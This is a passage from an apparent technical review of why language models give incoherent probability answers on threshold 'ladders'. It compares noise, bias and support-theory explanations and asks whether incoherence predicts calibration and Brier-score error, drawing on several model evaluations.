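Potash found this kind of irregularity in seven models tested in 2026. In six of them, a lean common to all items accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent violation. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost perfectly coherent on most items but consistently wrong on a few. These results make a fixed lean unlikely to be the main cause, but they don't rule out a pull towards 50%, because the effect of such a pull on Potash's test varies with the probabilities in each item.

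The gaps also grew when the models had more to work out. On synthetic items that stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055 in log-odds. On claims made up of several sub-claims, with the evidence described only in words, the average was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The same models averaged only 0.075 and 0.110 on simpler fault-diagnosis items with verbal descriptions, so vague wording alone does not explain the larger gaps. The gaps may have grown because longer problems give separate sessions more chances to diverge. However, when Potash reworded a question, answers with more reasoning were not visibly more or less coherent.

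A tester can check for this cause by copying the evidence and estimate from one rung's session into the others. If the contradiction disappears, it came from differences in the evidence or estimates between sessions. If it remains, the problem lies in how the model turns an estimate into a probability.

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a failure at that last step. In October 2025, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 forecast whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. It multiplied the 1.1 million ballots from the primary by the historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but turnout was over 2 million. Another session that relied on the same calculation could easily have given more than 25% to a higher threshold.

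A pull towards 50% doesn't explain this answer, because an estimate above the threshold suggests a probability above 50%, and the pull would not take that probability below 50%. FutureSearch found the case in an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### A lean towards "yes"

Suppose a model adds a constant c to every probability. The probabilities on the ladder stay in order, but those of an event and its complement sum to 1 + 2c, and those of five ranges that cover every possible value without overlapping sum to 1 + 5c. The tester can measure c by asking about every rung both ways, as "above 20" and "up to 20". These answers should average 0.5, so c is the amount by which their average exceeds 0.5.

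Li and colleagues used the same idea to show that a bias can depend on the form of the question. The table shows how far the average answers were from the coherent values, which are 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for its complement.

| Answers | "The label is X" | "The label is not X" | "The label is Y or Z" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 | −0.043 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the word "yes" | −0.095 | −0.169 | −0.232 |
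| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | +0.009 | +0.046 | Not asked |

Jev doesn't lean towards "yes" in general, because its answers to "Y or Z" are too low. Qwen leans towards "no" when the tester reads off the probability of "yes", but slightly towards "yes" when it states a number. For both Jev's answers and Qwen's stated numbers, the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 0.054 more than 1. That sum alone doesn't show that the excess comes mainly from the single labels for Jev and from the negated statements for Qwen.

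In *OptimismBench*, the probabilities for success and failure mostly added up to more than 100%, which also looks like a lean towards "yes". A pull towards 50% would have left the sums at 100%.

### A pull towards 50%

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed a model of human judgment in which random errors create a systematic bias. A person estimates a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened. Each case has a small chance e of being misread. If the event happened in a share p of the cases, the person correctly counts a share 1 − e of those and wrongly counts a share e of the rest. The average stated probability is therefore

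p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

The errors don't cancel, because a rare event has many more non-occurrences than occurrences to misread. With e = 0.1, a belief of 0.10 becomes 0.18 and a belief of 0.90 becomes 0.82. Averaging repeated answers only brings the result closer to these biased values.

In this example, a model has coherent beliefs about the solar share. It believes the probabilities that the share exceeds 10, 20, 30 and 40 are 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but it states 0.82, 0.58, 0.34 and 0.18.

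| Part | Belief | Stated | Implied by the stated exceedance answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 | 0 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24 | +0.10 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.58 − 0.34 = 0.24 | +0.10 |
| 30 to 40 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16 | +0.10 |
| Above 40 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

The exceedance probabilities are in the right order, and each sums to one with its complement. Without the range questions, this ladder would have an arbitrage profit of zero, even though the model nearly doubles the probability of a share above 40%. The range questions reveal the bias because each answer adds its own e, so the answers for n parts sum to 1 + (n − 2)e. The model that answers 0.5 to everything is the extreme case, with e = 0.5.

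The gaps also distinguish a pull towards 50% from a lean towards "yes". A pull towards 50% produces a gap of e for every range between two rungs, however probable the range is, and no gap for "up to 10". A lean of c towards "yes" produces a gap of c for every range between two rungs and a gap of 2c for "up to 10".

### Numbers in the question

*Anchoring* means that people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. On a ladder, anchoring would make the probabilities too high on the high rungs and too low on the low rungs, which looks like a pull towards 50%. Ranges would also tend to get probabilities that are too high, because each question draws the estimate towards its own range.

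To separate the two causes, the tester has to change the number while keeping the event the same. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes a suitable design for factual quantities. The prompt mentions a number about 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, and attributes it either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. The strength of anchoring is

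(ln estimate after high number − ln estimate after low number) / (ln high number − ln low number).

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to it. For example, if the true value is 30 and a model estimates 33 after seeing 45 but 27 after seeing 20, the index is about 0.25. It can be sensible for a model to follow a number from a reliable source, but not a random one. The same method would work on a ladder. A tester would ask about "above 20" several times, with a different irrelevant number in the prompt each time.

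The evidence on how strongly models anchor is mixed. Jhang cites Huang and colleagues, who found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models still anchored when told to ignore the anchor number.

On the solar ladder, the threshold could also influence the stated probability directly, since both are percentages. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are 0.62 for "above 20%" and 0.60 for "above 30%", but it moves each answer a fifth of the way towards the threshold. It would then state 0.536 and 0.540, which are in the wrong order. Restating the thresholds in terawatt-hours would remove this effect.

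### How psychologists explain the same patterns

Memory errors are not the only possible reason for a pull towards 50%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same average formula from a sensible way of dealing with little evidence. In their account, a person recalls or imagines N cases, of which S include the event. Reporting S/N would be too extreme for a small sample: someone who remembers one throw at a coconut, which knocked it down, would be certain of succeeding again. Instead, the person adds β imaginary cases to each side and reports

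(S + β) / (N + 2β).

With β = 1, the answer after one successful throw is 2/3. On average, this method gives the Costello and Watts formula with e = β/(N + 2β), so e = 0.1 when there are eight cases (N = 8) and β = 1. The adjustment improves accuracy if the prior it represents is roughly right, but it makes the average answers incoherent. Zhu and colleagues argue that someone who draws a new sample for every question can't give coherent answers anyway.

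The two models predict the same averages for simple events and their combinations, but they make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given ice. An ordinary ladder has no conditional questions, so we can't tell from its average answers whether a pull towards 50% comes from errors or from deliberate caution.

For questions that combine two conditions, Zhu and colleagues also allow for smaller samples, and Costello and Watts's later work allows for more noise. A range question combines two conditions, such as "above 20" and "not above 30". Suppose e is 0.1 for rungs but 0.2 for ranges, and the model's underlying probabilities are 0.10 for "above 20" and 0.09 for "20 to 30". Its stated probabilities would be 0.18 for the rung and 0.254 for the range inside it. This is the *conjunction fallacy*, where people rate "A and B" as more likely than A.

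Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain excess totals differently. They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The probability of A against an alternative B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The probabilities of an event and its complement therefore sum to one. But "not 20 to 30" lumps four other parts together, and people give this combined alternative less support than they would give its parts separately. If each of the five parts has a support of 1 and the alternative gets only 71% of the support of its four parts, each part gets a probability of 1/(1 + 0.71 × 4) = 0.26, and the five probabilities again total 1.30.

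Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 people at Stanford to judge a student's major from one course the student had taken. The major was always one of four social sciences, and participants judged the probability of each separately. Only seven participants gave probabilities that totalled 1 or less. The totals were larger when the course was typical of all four majors, such as statistics, than when it was atypical, such as modern physics.

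This result suggests a way to distinguish support theory from a constant pull towards 50%. With a constant e, the total for a ladder depends only on the number of parts. Under support theory, the total should also rise when the prompt adds evidence that makes every part seem more plausible. Another test is to *unpack* a range, describing "20 to 40" as "20 to 30 or 30 to 40". The longer description should get a higher probability under support theory but the same probability under the basic noise model.

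How the scale is divided also affects the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities shift towards equal shares for whatever categories the questioner lists, an effect they call *partition dependence*. It weakened as people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. With five ranges, each probability shifts towards 0.20. Since equal shares sum to one, the ladder can remain coherent despite this shift.

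The contradiction then appears only between ladders, and a tester can detect it by asking about the same event under two different divisions. Suppose a model's underlying probability for "above 40" is 0.10, but its answers shift a fifth of the way towards giving every listed part an equal share. If "above 40" is one of five listed parts, the answer is 0.12. If the tester instead lists eight parts, four of which make up "above 40", the answers for those four sum to 0.18.

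*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) combines the ideas in one model, where a judgment mixes support for the event with a prior that treats all listed parts as equally likely. In ladder tests, listing every range in every prompt, as Andrews and Sarkar do, keeps the suggested numbers constant, but it may also pull the answers towards giving each range the same probability. No coherence score for a single ladder would detect this bias.

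### What language models share with people

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found an early resemblance. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They then added and subtracted the answers in combinations that should equal zero. One was

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

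In the noise model, each answer contributes its own e, so this combination averages e. A combination with equal numbers of added and subtracted answers averages zero, and one with two extra added answers averages 2e. The language models' answers followed this pattern, as people's do. The larger models had smaller deviations, but none was fully coherent.

Repeated answers were also most variable near 0.5 and least variable near 0 and 1, as in people. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because answers near the ends of the scale have less room to vary. Zhu and Griffiths favor the Bayesian sampler as an explanation because training to predict the next word may lead to something like Bayesian inference, but they acknowledge that their data don't distinguish it from the noise model. They also note that a constant answer of 0.5 would produce similar deviations, so the pattern alone is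 weak evidence of what process produced it.

Jev provides a more detailed test. A constant pull would raise the average for its single labels from 1/3 to 1/3 + e/3, so the excess of 0.047 implies an e of about 0.14. The formula then predicts that answers to "Y or Z" should be 0.047 too low, close to the measured 0.043. But three other results don't fit:

- "Not X" describes the same event as "Y or Z", but Jev's answers to it were slightly too high.
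- With e = 0.14, average answers could never fall below 0.14 or rise above 0.86. Jev gave some labels probabilities of at most 0.10 or at least 0.90.
- In the Bayesian sampler with β = 1, an e of 0.14 means a sample of only about five cases. Repeated answers to an event with a probability of 1/3 would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15, but Jev's answers to identical requests differed by only 0.012 on average.

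The formula describes part of Jev's bias, but the human mechanisms behind it probably don't apply.

Support theory does not explain the answers any better. Jev's totals above 1 match its prediction, but unpacking "not X" into "Y or Z" lowered the probability instead of raising it, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen. This reversal is not unique to models, since Zhu and colleagues note that unpacking can also lower people's probabilities when the description names unlikely examples. Qwen's probabilities for the three labels, read from the probability of "yes", added up to only 0.71, whereas people's totals usually exceed 1.

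There may be no single bias that all models share. Jev and Qwen largely agreed about which labels were likely (a rank correlation of 0.87), but the sizes of their contradictions were only weakly related (0.18). In Potash's test, which included events combining several claims, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to rate the combinations too high compared with their own estimates of the parts, as people often do, while Gemini rated them too low. Some models are also more coherent than people. In a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues, cited by Jhang, the violation rate was 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for human judges.

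### Agents whose components answer different rungs

An agent may send different questions to different models or specialist components. The combined answers can then be incoherent even if each component's own answers are coherent. For example, one component might give 0.60 to "above 20" and another 0.64 to "above 30".

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, proves that an agent that simply collects its components' answers is guaranteed to be coherent only when no logical rule connects questions answered by different components. A ladder split between components never meets this condition, since each rung's probability limits the others. Kotawala tested four models on 1,876 sets of related questions, and the combined answers were incoherent in 33% to 94% of the sets.

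In one example, four specialist models each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the largest stock-market debut by a US AI startup in 2026. The sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities summed to 2.50. A pull towards 50% can't fully explain this, because it could raise the total for four sectors to at most 2. Each specialist was asked only a yes-or-no question about its own sector, so nothing in the question prompted it to account for the other three. But telling the models the full set of outcomes did not solve the problem, and neither did giving them search results or having another model combine the answers.

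If answers from different components contradict each other but answers from the same component do not, the cause may be that the ladder was split between components. The tester can confirm this by having one component answer the whole ladder. If every component answers the whole ladder coherently, the average of their answers is also coherent, but an agent with four components then needs four times as many answers.

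### Whether one distribution lies behind the answers

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both assume that a person has coherent underlying probabilities and distorts them when answering. A language model may have no such probabilities. It could construct a new answer for each question, and then the tester would have no single distribution to recover.

Li and colleagues take this view of ordinary language models, writing that "an LLM has no single probability for an answer". Their strongest evidence is that Qwen's two kinds of answer err in opposite directions. For a label and its negation, the probabilities of "yes" sum to 0.26 less than one, while the stated numbers sum to 0.05 more than one. Jev also gave different probabilities to the same label depending on whether it answered yes-or-no questions or chose from a list. The average difference was 0.091, and rescaling the yes-or-no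 answers to sum to one did not reduce it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could still have one underlying distribution that each answer format distorts differently.

A ladder allows a partial test of this explanation. The solar ladder has eight questions, but a distribution over its five parts has only four free values. Adding e makes five, which leaves three answers for the test. If the explanation is right, the gap for "up to 10" should be zero and the other three gaps should be equal, apart from noise. The actual gaps differ in size and sign, so they would fail the test unless the model's answers were very noisy.

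If many ladders fit this pattern, that would support the view that the answers come from one distribution with a simple distortion, although a model that constructs each answer separately could still produce the same pattern. A poor fit would be evidence against this particular distortion, but not against every possible one. The gaps also don't show whether the model is misreporting on purpose, since deliberate misreporting could imitate any of these patterns.

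## Whether violations predict calibration error

A contradiction proves that a ladder contains some error, but the amount it proves is usually small. It is harder to tell whether large violations also predict further error, which nobody can measure until the outcomes are known. Models that contradict themselves more tend to have worse Brier scores. There is less evidence on calibration error, and some of it suggests the opposite relationship.

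### What follows by logic

The true probabilities of a ladder's events are always coherent, so the gap of 0.19 in the solar ladder between "above 20" and the sum of its two parts means that at least one of these three answers is wrong by at least 0.063. The errors could be much larger, because a model can also be wrong in ways that keep its answers coherent.

The gap also gives a minimum amount by which the model could have lowered its Brier score. The outcomes, coded as 0 or 1, obey the same rule as the true probabilities, so the 0.19 is part of the model's error wherever the solar share ends up. Moving each of the three answers by 0.063 to close the gap would reduce the sum of their squared errors by 0.19²/3, or about 0.012, in every possible outcome. That is 0.004 per answer, compared with an average Brier score of 0.094 for the ladder's exceedance answers. In general, for a set of n answers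 with an arbitrage profit of ε, some coherent set would have had an average Brier score at least ε²/n lower, whatever happened. For Mistral Small 3.2, which had the highest profit in the stock-return test, this minimum reduction is only about 0.003.

Gaps that consistently point in one direction prove more. Jev's answers for three exclusive labels averaged 0.380 instead of 1/3, so they were too high on average, whichever labels were correct. This also gives a minimum for calibration error, because the gaps in the separate groups of answers can't average 0.047 unless their absolute values average at least as much:

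Σ (Nⱼ/N)|fⱼ − dⱼ| ≥ |Σ (Nⱼ/N)(fⱼ − dⱼ)| = 0.380 − 0.333 = 0.047.

A rule that compares parts with a whole gives a weaker result. If the probabilities for "20 to 30" and "above 30" added up to 0.19 more than the probability for "above 20", on average over many ladders, at least one of the three kinds of question would have an average bias of 0.063 or more. To detect it, the tester would have to compute calibration separately for each kind, because answers that are too low on one rung could otherwise cancel answers that are too high on a range.

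Even large gaps don't prove an average bias if their direction varies. In the earlier example with questions about rain and dry weather, the forecaster was perfectly calibrated even though the two answers contradicted each other by 0.2 on half of all days.

Less of this cancellation is possible when answers are close to 0 or 1. In Kato's example of four pairs whose gaps average zero, one pair gives 0 to an event and 0.75 to its complement. If the event never happens in these cases, its complement always does, so 0.75 is too low. If the event sometimes happens, 0 is too low. Even when the outcomes in all four pairs favor the forecaster as much as possible, the calibration error is 0.0625. A tester can therefore sometimes prove miscalibration from the pattern of answers even when the average gap is zero.

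Random noise affects coherence much more visibly than accuracy. If each answer has independent noise with variance s², the expected Brier score rises by s², but the mean squared gap between the sum of two parts and their whole rises by 3s². Suppose two models differ only in their noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.02 for one and 0.10 for the other. Their typical gaps would be about 0.035 and 0.17, but their expected Brier scores would differ by less than 0.01. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 700 independent questions if even a perfect forecaster would score 0.20 on them.

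### Comparisons between models

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models, with and without written reasoning. They compared each forecaster's average Brier score on resolved questions with its average violation on each kind of check. They left out any forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question, because very poor forecasters could have inflated the correlations.

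| Check | Forecasting sites, logarithmic score | Forecasting sites, frequentist score | News, logarithmic score | News, frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Additivity | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Event and complement | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

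A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions.

Implication is the closest of these checks to a ladder's order rule, and it predicted accuracy slightly less well than the MMLU exam in all four columns. Additivity, which is closest to the range rule, did better than the exam in three columns. In the fourth, its correlation was only 0.20, although the frequentist score gave 0.67 for the same answers. Cautious forecasters may explain the negative correlations for complements, since pulling forecasts towards 50% makes them less informative without affecting this check.

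The conditional check predicted accuracy best. It tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. An ordinary ladder has no conditional questions, but a tester could add one, such as "If the solar share is above 20%, what is the probability that it is above 30%?" The answer multiplied by S(20) should equal S(30). It would be worth testing whether this check predicts accuracy equally well on ladders.

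The individual correlations are imprecise. Eight models with two prompts each would give at most sixteen forecasters. With sixteen, the 95% interval is about 0.02 to 0.80 for a correlation of 0.51, and about −0.32 to 0.64 for 0.21. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 for individual checks, so it probably overstates the true relationship, although the conditional check's other three correlations are also high.

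Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship on true ladders. When they ranked their fifteen models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score on stock returns, the rank correlation was 0.91. The 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.97 if we treat the models as independent, but they aren't fully independent, since five are versions of Claude and three are versions of GPT-5.6.

The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while their profits differed by a factor of almost 100. Most of each Brier score came from chance. If returns followed a normal distribution, someone who knew that distribution exactly would still expect an average score of about 0.205 on the 14 events. Chance also makes models harder to distinguish by accuracy. The confidence interval for the difference in Brier score excluded zero for 32 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 101 pairs for profit.

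These are Brier scores, but the differences between them may mostly reflect calibration. Days when a stock rises or falls sharply are very hard to predict, so probably no model was much better than the others at identifying them. If so, this is the best available evidence on calibration error in ladders. The training data of several models may include the test period, and a model that had memorized the returns would give answers that are both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation. However, the prompts did not name the companies, and GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, came out before the first return in the test.

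Potash reports similar results for seven models on problems with known probabilities. The paper's average gaps and average errors have a rank correlation of about 0.85, but seven models are too few for a precise estimate.

All of these comparisons could reflect general ability. A more capable model may both contradict itself less and forecast better, even if neither affects the other. Paleka and colleagues don't report how strongly violations correlate with MMLU results, but suppose the correlation between violations and MMLU error rates were 0.7. Adjusting for MMLU results would then reduce the implication check's correlation from 0.51 to about 0.21 on the forecasting-site questions and eliminate it on the news questions. The conditional check's correlation would fall only from 0.92 to about 0.90. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models are both more consistent and more accurate,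 and making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate.

### Comparisons within one model

General ability can't explain a relationship between the answers of a single model. Potash provides the most detailed evidence of this kind, using problems whose correct probabilities are known exactly. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives their past record and says how often careful and careless sources are right. In separate sessions, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers are 0.307 for closure, 0.258 for a careful source, 0.114 for closure if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. They fit together because

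0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The gap is the difference between the model's direct answer and the one its other answers imply. Potash compared the size of this gap with how far the direct answer was from the correct probability, measuring both in log-odds.

| Model | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Mean error, gap at most 0.1 | Mean error, gap above 0.5 | Cases with gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
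| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.76) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 (0.39 to 0.68) | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.66) | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 (0.33 to 0.64) | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 (0.30 to 0.66) | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.55) | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

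For every model, answers with large gaps were on average at least twice as far from the truth as answers with small gaps. Gemini's most incoherent answers had an average error of 1.68 in log-odds, which is about the difference between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.84.

Part of this relationship is unavoidable, as Potash points out. The gap can't be larger than the sum of the errors in the direct and implied answers, so a large gap requires a large error in at least one of them. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation would already be about 0.37, which is inside the 95% interval for four of the seven models. Gaps are still useful in this case because they identify less accurate answers, but the correlations are weak evidence that incoherence reveals anything beyond the errors that make it up.

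Differences in difficulty could explain correlations above this benchmark. The average error of the direct answers was 0.09 on problems that stated every probability and 0.69 on problems that used words such as "usually". The models' gaps were also mostly larger on the second kind. Combining easy and hard problems therefore creates a correlation even if larger gaps don't predict larger errors among equally hard problems. The errors on the verbal problems also depend partly on which number a model assigns to "usually", which has no single correct value.

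A large gap also doesn't show which answer to distrust. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's cases but only 28% of Haiku's.

In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia test, a model's total confidence in ten candidate answers was higher on average when it was wrong. This result depends less on the built-in relationship. If the model recognized when it didn't know the answer, the totals would be lower on the questions it got wrong. If it firmly believed its wrong answers, the totals would be about the same whether it was right or wrong. Many of the totals for wrongly answered questions were close to zero, which suggests that the model sometimes recognized its ignorance, but others were far above 1. The researchers found the same tendency toward higher totals on a harder set of factual questions and in short biographies.

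This suggests that probabilities for a ladder's ranges that sum to well over 1 may also indicate overconfidence. The comparison is limited because a list of ten candidates may omit the correct answer, so a low total can be reasonable. A ladder's ranges include every possible value, so their probabilities should sum to 1 even if the model knows nothing about the quantity.

### When calibration and coherence diverge

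Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration and coherence are largely separate properties. They measured how confident each model was in its answers to factual questions by asking it to state a number, by reading off the probability it assigned to "true" when checking its answer, or by asking the question 16 times and counting how many answers agreed.

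In the main test, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreement between repeated answers was much better calibrated than the other two measures but looked much less coherent than the stated numbers. Its root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large differences extra weight, was 0.25, compared with at least 0.70 for the other two. But it broke an order rule on 31% of questions, while the stated numbers broke it on 4.9%.

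This happened because the stated numbers were nearly all close to 1. Two answers of 1 are never in the wrong order, and a model that answers 0.5 to everything passes an order test for the same reason. But the stated confidences in different answers to the same question missed a total of 1 by about 5 on average. Agreement always sums to 1 because it consists of shares of the same 16 answers. Checking sums can reveal a problem that an order test misses, which is another reason to include the range questions in a ladder.

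The 31% rate probably overstates incoherence. The test used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model's confidence in its answer should not be higher than its confidence when the prompt names the director and asks only for the birthplace. But naming the director also gives the model new information. A model might wrongly believe that a famous director made the film and be very confident about that person's birthplace. If the prompt then names a little-known director, lower confidence is reasonable. Shares of only 16 answers are also noisy, so some pairs will be in the wrong order by chance.

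Matta and colleagues also examined three changes that reduced calibration error. Two of their coherence measures appear in the table. The *product gap* is the difference between the confidence in a two-step answer and the product of the confidences in its steps. The *rewording gap* is the difference in confidence between equivalent versions of a question.

| Change | Calibration error | Product gap | Rewording gap |
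|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-3.1-70B further on human preferences | 0.365 → 0.325 | 15% larger | Not stated |
| Asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step | 0.271 → 0.212 | 0.244 → 0.144 | 0.498 → 0.488 |
| Using 16 answers instead of 4, in six models | 0.436 → 0.339 | Not stated | 0.438 → 0.508 |

According to the paper's summary, lowering calibration error leaves violations of the probability rules unchanged, but the detailed results are more mixed. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the product gap by 41%, so calibration and coherence improved together, though sensitivity to rewording stayed almost the same. Preference training improved calibration but worsened the product gap. The third change only made the measurement of the models' confidence more precise, which can lower calibration error without changing the models.

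Matta and colleagues tested these changes on 200 questions per task, and none of the tasks was a ladder. Their results show that calibration can improve without coherence improving, so a good calibration score can't replace a coherence test. The two may still be related in general, since both improved in the clearest comparison.

### Coherent answers in the wrong place

Coherent answers are also often badly miscalibrated, because coherence doesn't depend on where a model places its distribution.

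Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts for a quantity. Five such values in rising order always define a coherent distribution. The tests included future turns of the strategy game Freeciv and measles cases in US states before there was a vaccine. If the models were calibrated, about 90% of outcomes would fall below their 90th percentiles and about 50% below their medians. At the longest range in the game, only 61% fell below the 90th percentile. For measles cases 16 weeks ahead, only 21% did, and only 10% fell below the median.

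The study also found that measures of forecast quality can disagree about whether more capable models forecast better. More capable models, as ranked by an index of benchmark results, placed their 90% values higher, which made these values better calibrated. But these models had worse CRPS. At the longest range in the game, the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.42 by CRPS, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45 by Brier score.

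The disagreement comes from the scoring rule, not the form of the questions. The researchers used the five values to calculate the probability of exceeding a single threshold, then computed a Brier score for that probability. On the four of the game's six quantities that could fall sharply, the correlation with capability was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS. A few enormous overestimates can greatly worsen an average CRPS but have little effect on the Brier score at a moderate threshold. In one forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices, then gave middle values about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome.

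To detect the overestimates, a ladder needs some thresholds far above the values that people consider likely. With the measles data, the researchers tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models had better Brier scores at every one. A ladder that covered only this range would have missed the overestimates.

The failure also depends on the quantity. The correlation between capability and forecast quality, measured by CRPS, was −0.62 in simulated epidemics, where cases grew exponentially and then fell, and +0.61 in simulated series with steady growth and a similar fall. The rules of coherence are the same for both kinds of series, so a coherence test cannot distinguish between them.

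Other tests of coherent answers found similar problems. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions from the news and let them search a collection of articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained the outcome 79.1% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5%. In a related test, models gave wider intervals when asked for higher confidence, as coherence requires, but the intervals were too narrow at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels.

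Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked models for a whole distribution for each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of conditions. The models chose a standard type of distribution and gave its parameters, which guaranteed that every answer was coherent. On salary statistics, OpenAI's o4-mini had a CRPS 2.4 times as high as that of a simple estimate from five data points. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, it was 4.6 times as high. Coherence can't predict such differences here, because every model's answers were coherent.

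### How to test the relationship

A convincing study would ask one model about several hundred ladders, including their ranges, and score the contradictions before the outcomes are known. It would then test whether the model's probabilities were less well calibrated on ladders with larger violations. Using one model at a time rules out differences in general ability as an explanation. Repeating the study with other models would show whether the result holds for them too. A study that also compares models could use the controls of Merrill and colleagues, who adjusted for each model's developer, looked at OpenAI's models alone, and repeated the analysis with one model from each product line.

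The analysis needs to include the stated probabilities. In the test by Li and colleagues, Jev's gaps were about eight times as large for answers near 0.5 as for answers near 0 or 1. Brier scores are also higher near 0.5, even for a perfectly calibrated model, whose expected score is 0.25 for an answer of 0.5 and 0.0475 for an answer of 0.05. Violations and Brier scores would therefore be correlated even if the model had no calibration error.

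Subtracting the expected score solves this problem:

excess score = (p − y)² − p(1 − p).

If the model is calibrated, the excess of its Brier score over the expected score averages zero at every stated probability. The excess is positive on average if the model is overconfident and negative if it is underconfident. For example, answers of 0.9 for events that happen 70% of the time have an average Brier score of 0.25 and an expected score of 0.09, so the excess is 0.16. If violations predict overconfidence, the excess should rise with them. The excess doesn't reliably detect a bias towards "yes", because such a bias makes low probabilities too moderate and high ones too extreme, and these effects can cancel out. The average of p − y, the stated probability minus the outcome, would detect it.

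Harder questions may produce both larger violations and larger errors. Forecasts ten years ahead, for example, may have more of both than forecasts for next month. The study should therefore compare ladders with similar time horizons and subjects, and it could use disagreement between other models as an additional measure of difficulty. It should also correct the violations for how much the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, since a tester who wants only to find unstable answers could just repeat the questions.

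One outcome settles every rung of a ladder, so the rungs aren't independent, and this analysis also has to resample whole quantities. The study would need about 190 independent quantities to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, or about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

Even separate quantities can depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected many political and economic questions about 2025. A model that was certain of the winner could look excellent or terrible on all of them. The paper recommends several test periods, each with its own forecasting date. It also warns that a model may know about events after its official training cutoff, and that searches restricted to older pages can still return later information. Using questions that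 resolve after the model's release, and giving the model no access to later pages, avoids most of these problems.

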